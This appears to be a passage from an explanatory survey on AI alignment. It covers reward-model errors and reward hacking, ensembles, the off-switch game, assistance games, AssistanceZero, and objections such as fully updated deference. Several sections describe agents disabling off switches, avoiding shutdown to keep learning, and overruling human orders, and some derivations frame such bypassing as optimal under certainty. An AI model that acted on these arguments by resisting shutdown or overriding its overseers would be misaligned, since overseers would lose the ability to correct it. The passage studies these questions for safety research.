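*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in the learned reward have an exponentially larger effect as κ gets smaller. For example, suppose 1% of the reference model's answers contain useless padding, the reward model wrongly scores those answers 2 points higher, and all answers are otherwise equal. The share of padded answers then rises to 7% with κ = 1 and to 97% with κ = 0.25.

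How much optimisation a limit allows also depends on the training method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on a summarisation task and a safety task. For a given KL divergence, picking the best of several answers achieved close to the highest possible learned reward, while two common reinforcement-learning methods achieved much less.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the divergence can fail if the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the reference model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A new model that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 1, while the divergence is only about 0.006. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones aren't rare enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward this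 way and still be no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that didn't seem to have such errors, but warn that future ones might.

The limit can also depend on what the reward model has learned about. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features differ from those of the starting model's usual answers. It derives this penalty from a pessimistic estimate of the reward, which is lower where the reward model is more uncertain. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty backfired because the robots exploited errors in it.

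### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and then choose actions by their mean score, their lowest score, or their mean score minus a multiple of the variance. If six of ten models score the lit path 4 points above the road and four score it 4 points below, these rules give the same results as the agent's probabilities did.

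Ensembles also need a reference point, because comparisons determine only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, and each model's zero is arbitrary. Before taking the lowest score, a developer has to put the scores on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each reward model's average score for the reference model's answers.

A small ensemble of reward models gives only a rough measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. They also point out that standard training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes the models' confidence less reliable.

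Averaging reward models reduces their independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using learned rewards instead of the true one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so four times as many models would halve it. But the proof assumes that the errors average out to zero across possible reward models, so it doesn't cover errors that all the models share.

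Shared errors occur in practice. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models judged a language model's solutions to school maths problems, and their combined judgement was the reward. The solutions became more accurate at first, but with longer training their accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator had led to the same collapse.

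Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the last stage. Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, so developers often let the members share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison of two such designs, in which adding a small set of trainable weights for each member worked better against reward hacking than giving each member only its own final layer.

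An ensemble can reveal ambiguity in the courier's records, but not an error that all its models share. Ten models with different starting weights will divide her 8-minute penalty differently between grass and darkness, so their estimates for the lit path will differ, and a cautious agent can respond to that. But if she underestimates every detour by 3 minutes, and all ten models assume that she knows the true times, they will all estimate a penalty of 8 minutes when the correct figure is 5.

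## Asking people and deferring to them

The agent that had to choose between the lit path and the road could first ask the courier whether she minds grass. The path has a 60% chance of being better for her than the road by 4 and a 40% chance of being worse by 4, so sending her by the path without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 more than the road on average. If she answers correctly, the agent will send her by the path only when it is better, which raises the average gain over the road to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

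The difference, 1.6, is the value of information. The agent should ask if answering would burden her less than losing 1.6 minutes. The answer is worth far more if it also settles the route for 20 later trips. An agent that is already 95% sure gains only 0.2 from asking, because acting at once is worth 3.6 and acting after an answer is worth 3.8.

A free and correct answer never has negative value, since at worst it leaves the agent's choice unchanged. An agent that replaced its candidate rewards with their average would not account for this value.

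### The off-switch game

The same calculation can show whether a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead".

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants to do something that is worth U to the person. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

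- Act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- Tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

In the courier example, the agent plans to send her by the lit path. If she switches the agent off, she takes the road. A rational courier will switch the agent off exactly when the path is worse for her, so waiting is worth 2.4, the same as a correct answer to the question.

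The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. If the person is rational,

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Here they are 2.4 and 1.6, and Δ is the smaller of the two, 1.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem is that, when the person is rational, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the courier will prefer the path still gains slightly by waiting (Δ = 0.04).

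This works because the person's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random on a fifth of trips, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agent would then do better to disable the switch and earn 0.8.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose the courier makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the path is good or bad for her. Waiting is then worth

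0.6 × (1 − ε) × 4 − 0.4 × ε × 4 = 2.4 − 4ε,

which is more than 0.8 only if ε is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the agent's own best guess is wrong. With equal stakes on both sides, the agent should defer exactly when the courier is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 95% confidence, it should defer only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

If she is noisily rational with β = 0.347, as in the earlier examples, she makes the better choice 80% of the time when 4 minutes are at stake. Waiting is then worth 1.6, so the agent should still defer to her. But if the agent were certain that the path was better for her, waiting would be worth 3.2 and acting 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass the person unless she is perfectly rational. As an example of justified disobedience, they describe a self-driving car that is taking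 a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

For a noisily rational person and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply this rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they didn't. More uncertainty about U therefore strengthens the incentive to defer, while a strongly positive or negative expected U weakens it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis beyond noisy rationality.

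In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warranted increased its deference but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Deferring to a person also makes sense only if consulting them takes little of their attention. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave that the main conclusions of the off-switch game hold only if giving feedback is no burden to the person. If checking each plan took the courier 2 minutes, waiting would be worth at most 0.4, and the agent should send her by the path without consulting her.

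### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small case of an assistance game, in which a person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function. The reward depends on parameters θ, such as how much the courier minds grass, which only the person knows at the start. At each step, both choose an action and receive the reward r(s, a_person, a_agent; θ), and the state changes. The person's policy can depend on θ, while the agent's can depend only on what has happened so far. Alan Fern and colleagues studied such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the version in which the person and the agent are both players.

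Ordinary IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an assistance game, she does better if the agent understands her, so she has a reason to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that designers should expect people to depart from the best behaviour for the task to communicate what they want.

Suppose the courier does mind grass, but the agent is 90% sure that she minds only the dark. She has one trip to correct it, and on that trip the road takes 12 minutes longer than a lit grass path. On that trip alone, the path is better for her by 4 minutes. But she is 13 times as likely to take the road if she minds grass (20%) as if she doesn't (1.5%), so taking it raises the agent's odds that she minds grass from 1:9 to 13:9. The agent will then stop sending her over grass when the road adds only 4 minutes. Taking the road therefore loses her 4 minutes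 once, but she gains 4 minutes on every such trip afterwards.

The agent also has to interpret her lesson correctly. If it considers other possible penalties and mistakes the trip for an ordinary choice, it may conclude that she would normally walk 12 extra minutes to avoid grass.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how ordinary inference can fall short even when the person chooses perfectly. Suppose the courier either wants to stop at the bakery in particular or would be equally happy with the bakery or the café next door. The agent considers these two possibilities equally likely, then sees her go to the bakery. She would always do this if she wanted the bakery in particular, and half the time if either shop would do, so the agent's probability that she wants the bakery in particular rises only to two thirds. The paper's remedy is for each side to take the other into account.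 If either shop would do, she can go to the café to make that clear, which lets the agent conclude from a trip to the bakery that she wants the bakery in particular.

### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the agent has to plan while uncertain about the goal and predict how a person will respond. Earlier studies mostly used small grids with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in the computer game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or breaking a block gives both players a reward of 1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it moves the structure further away.

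An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and reduced the reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own actions, but they warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

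AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search algorithm based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of each house, while the best version of PPO built 7%.

The quality of the assistant also depended on how the person was simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with their behaviour. Models trained only to earn reward, including a noisily rational one, predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people. Models that copied people predicted well but built too slowly. A combination of copying and planning came close on both measures and generally produced the best assistants.

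They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One learned to predict what the person would do next, and the other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant, with a simulated person | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
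|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people each built one house five times: first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several of its helpful behaviours came from learning about the goal during play. For example, when someone broke a block because a wall was too tall, AssistanceZero removed the other blocks at that height.

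This is good evidence that an agent can plan under uncertainty about a complicated goal and be useful to real people. The study didn't compare this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues found hard to apply to the game, or test whether the assistant would accept shutdown. The people had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the designers had given the assistant the correct form of the reward. Most objections to relying on uncertainty concern cases where one of these conditions doesn't hold.

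Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. A coding assistant's reward could come from tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hasn't noticed.

### What obedience costs

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference in the off-switch game. The agent's uncertainty must be well calibrated, the person must be rational enough, and the agent must have no other way to get the same information. The objections below test these conditions with theorems, simulations and informal arguments. None uses experiments with people or current language models.

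In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot learns her reward from her orders and eventually follows only the ones that are best for her. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it takes longer to learn what she wants.

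For example, suppose the courier orders the agent to use the path, although the road takes only 4 minutes longer. Overruling her helps if the order is a mistake, but makes her worse off if it reflects a preference the agent can't observe.

The theorems assume that the robot's model contains everything the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still learned the right reward. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

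They also propose that the robot obey its first few orders without exception and use them to check its model. For each order, it checks whether the reward that best explains the order would have led it to choose the same action. Suppose its model allows only penalties for minutes, grass and darkness, and the courier orders a long, dark grass path instead of a short, lit road. No combination of these penalties can explain her order, perhaps because she is avoiding a dog, which the model doesn't include. If the robot often receives orders its model can't explain, it should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't harm the others.

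### Errors that remove the reason to defer

An agent can also be wrong in ways it gives no probability to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a game in which programmers give the agent the correct form of the reward 90% of the time and one with a sign error 10% of the time. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The faulty agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It is uncertain about θ and listens to the person, but it prefers the risky action whatever she tells it.

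In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases reduce her expected reward by 2.5, while the most she can gain in any other case is 2, so she loses on average. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores the instruction to use it. If the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives her an expected reward of 0.9.

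Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. If the courier's agent gives zero probability to her minding grass, no answer or correction can raise that probability, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives the agent a reason to disable the switch. He concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

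Even if shutdown is hard-coded, a faulty agent may avoid situations in which the person can press the switch. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it do so when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly matches what it expects to lose, it is indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a trivial benefit can lead it to avoid the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to solve such problems by converting a given goal into one under which the agent accepts updates.

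Carey's agent has the wrong reward function, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether a right one exists. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and that the agent is uncertain what it is. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, there is no such function for the agent to estimate. The paper still considers the explicit uncertainty a real improvement on standard IRL. One response is to change how the game represents preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) bases the game on preferences between acts and argues for letting these be incomplete, so that a person need not rank every pair.

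### After the agent has finished learning

The best-known objection is the problem of fully updated deference, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised in a dispute with Russell's group at Berkeley. The essay *updated deference* grants that an uncertain agent may prefer shutdown to acting on its present guess, because people know more about the true reward than it does. But the agent may instead be able to keep running, learn what people know by observing them, and then act on that knowledge.

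If the courier errs 20% of the time and the agent can learn for certain whether she minds grass, the options are worth the following on each later trip:

| What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|
| Acts on its present guess | 0.8 |
| Lets her decide | 1.6 |
| Learns whether she minds grass, then decides | 2.4 |

An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, and they note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

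Refusing to defer does no harm if the agent has learned the true reward, but it is dangerous if the agent has become certain of a false one. The courier from the earlier example thinks every detour by road is 3 minutes shorter than it is, so the agent infers that avoiding the path is worth 8 minutes to her, when it is worth 5. If she learns the true times after the agent has observed 10,000 trips, and then objects to a 7-minute detour, the agent will treat her objection as a mistake, since its model gives a 41% chance that she chooses wrongly in this situation. If the agent gives all trips equal weight, it will need about 5,000 new ones to bring its estimate below 7 minutes.

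*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask about colours but no reason to let anyone stop it making paperclips.

*updated deference* argues that making an agent believe it can't learn the true reward from what people do would remove its reason to defer, because it defers only when it thinks their behaviour is a good guide to that reward. If it expects to learn nothing more, it can average over its remaining uncertainty and act as if it had a single fixed reward. The essay suggests looking for a way to make an agent believe that its own conclusions will be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including that belief. It doesn't work out a method for this.

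The argument is informal, and it is stronger when the agent has more left to learn. A route planner keeps meeting new questions, such as whether the courier minds ice, and each gives it a reason to consult her before acting. But that reason weakens as the planner learns, and it doesn't protect against errors in the model the planner learns from. If designers could guarantee that further learning would lead to the true reward, they would have much less need for an off switch.

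### Private information

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption while keeping the person perfectly rational. In their example, someone wants to delete files and knows which version of an operating system she has. An assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth:

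| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. This is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because she then knows that the code is modern whenever it asks. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average, the most they can achieve. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts in a rational person's interest without asking her.

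Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never deferring is among the best if the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving her more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when she knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

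Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that always defers would almost never defer if it had one more possible message to choose from. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. In the file example, it only has to say which code it has. The person can then run the code in exactly the two cases where it works, which is worth 2 on average, more than the assistant could get by acting without asking.
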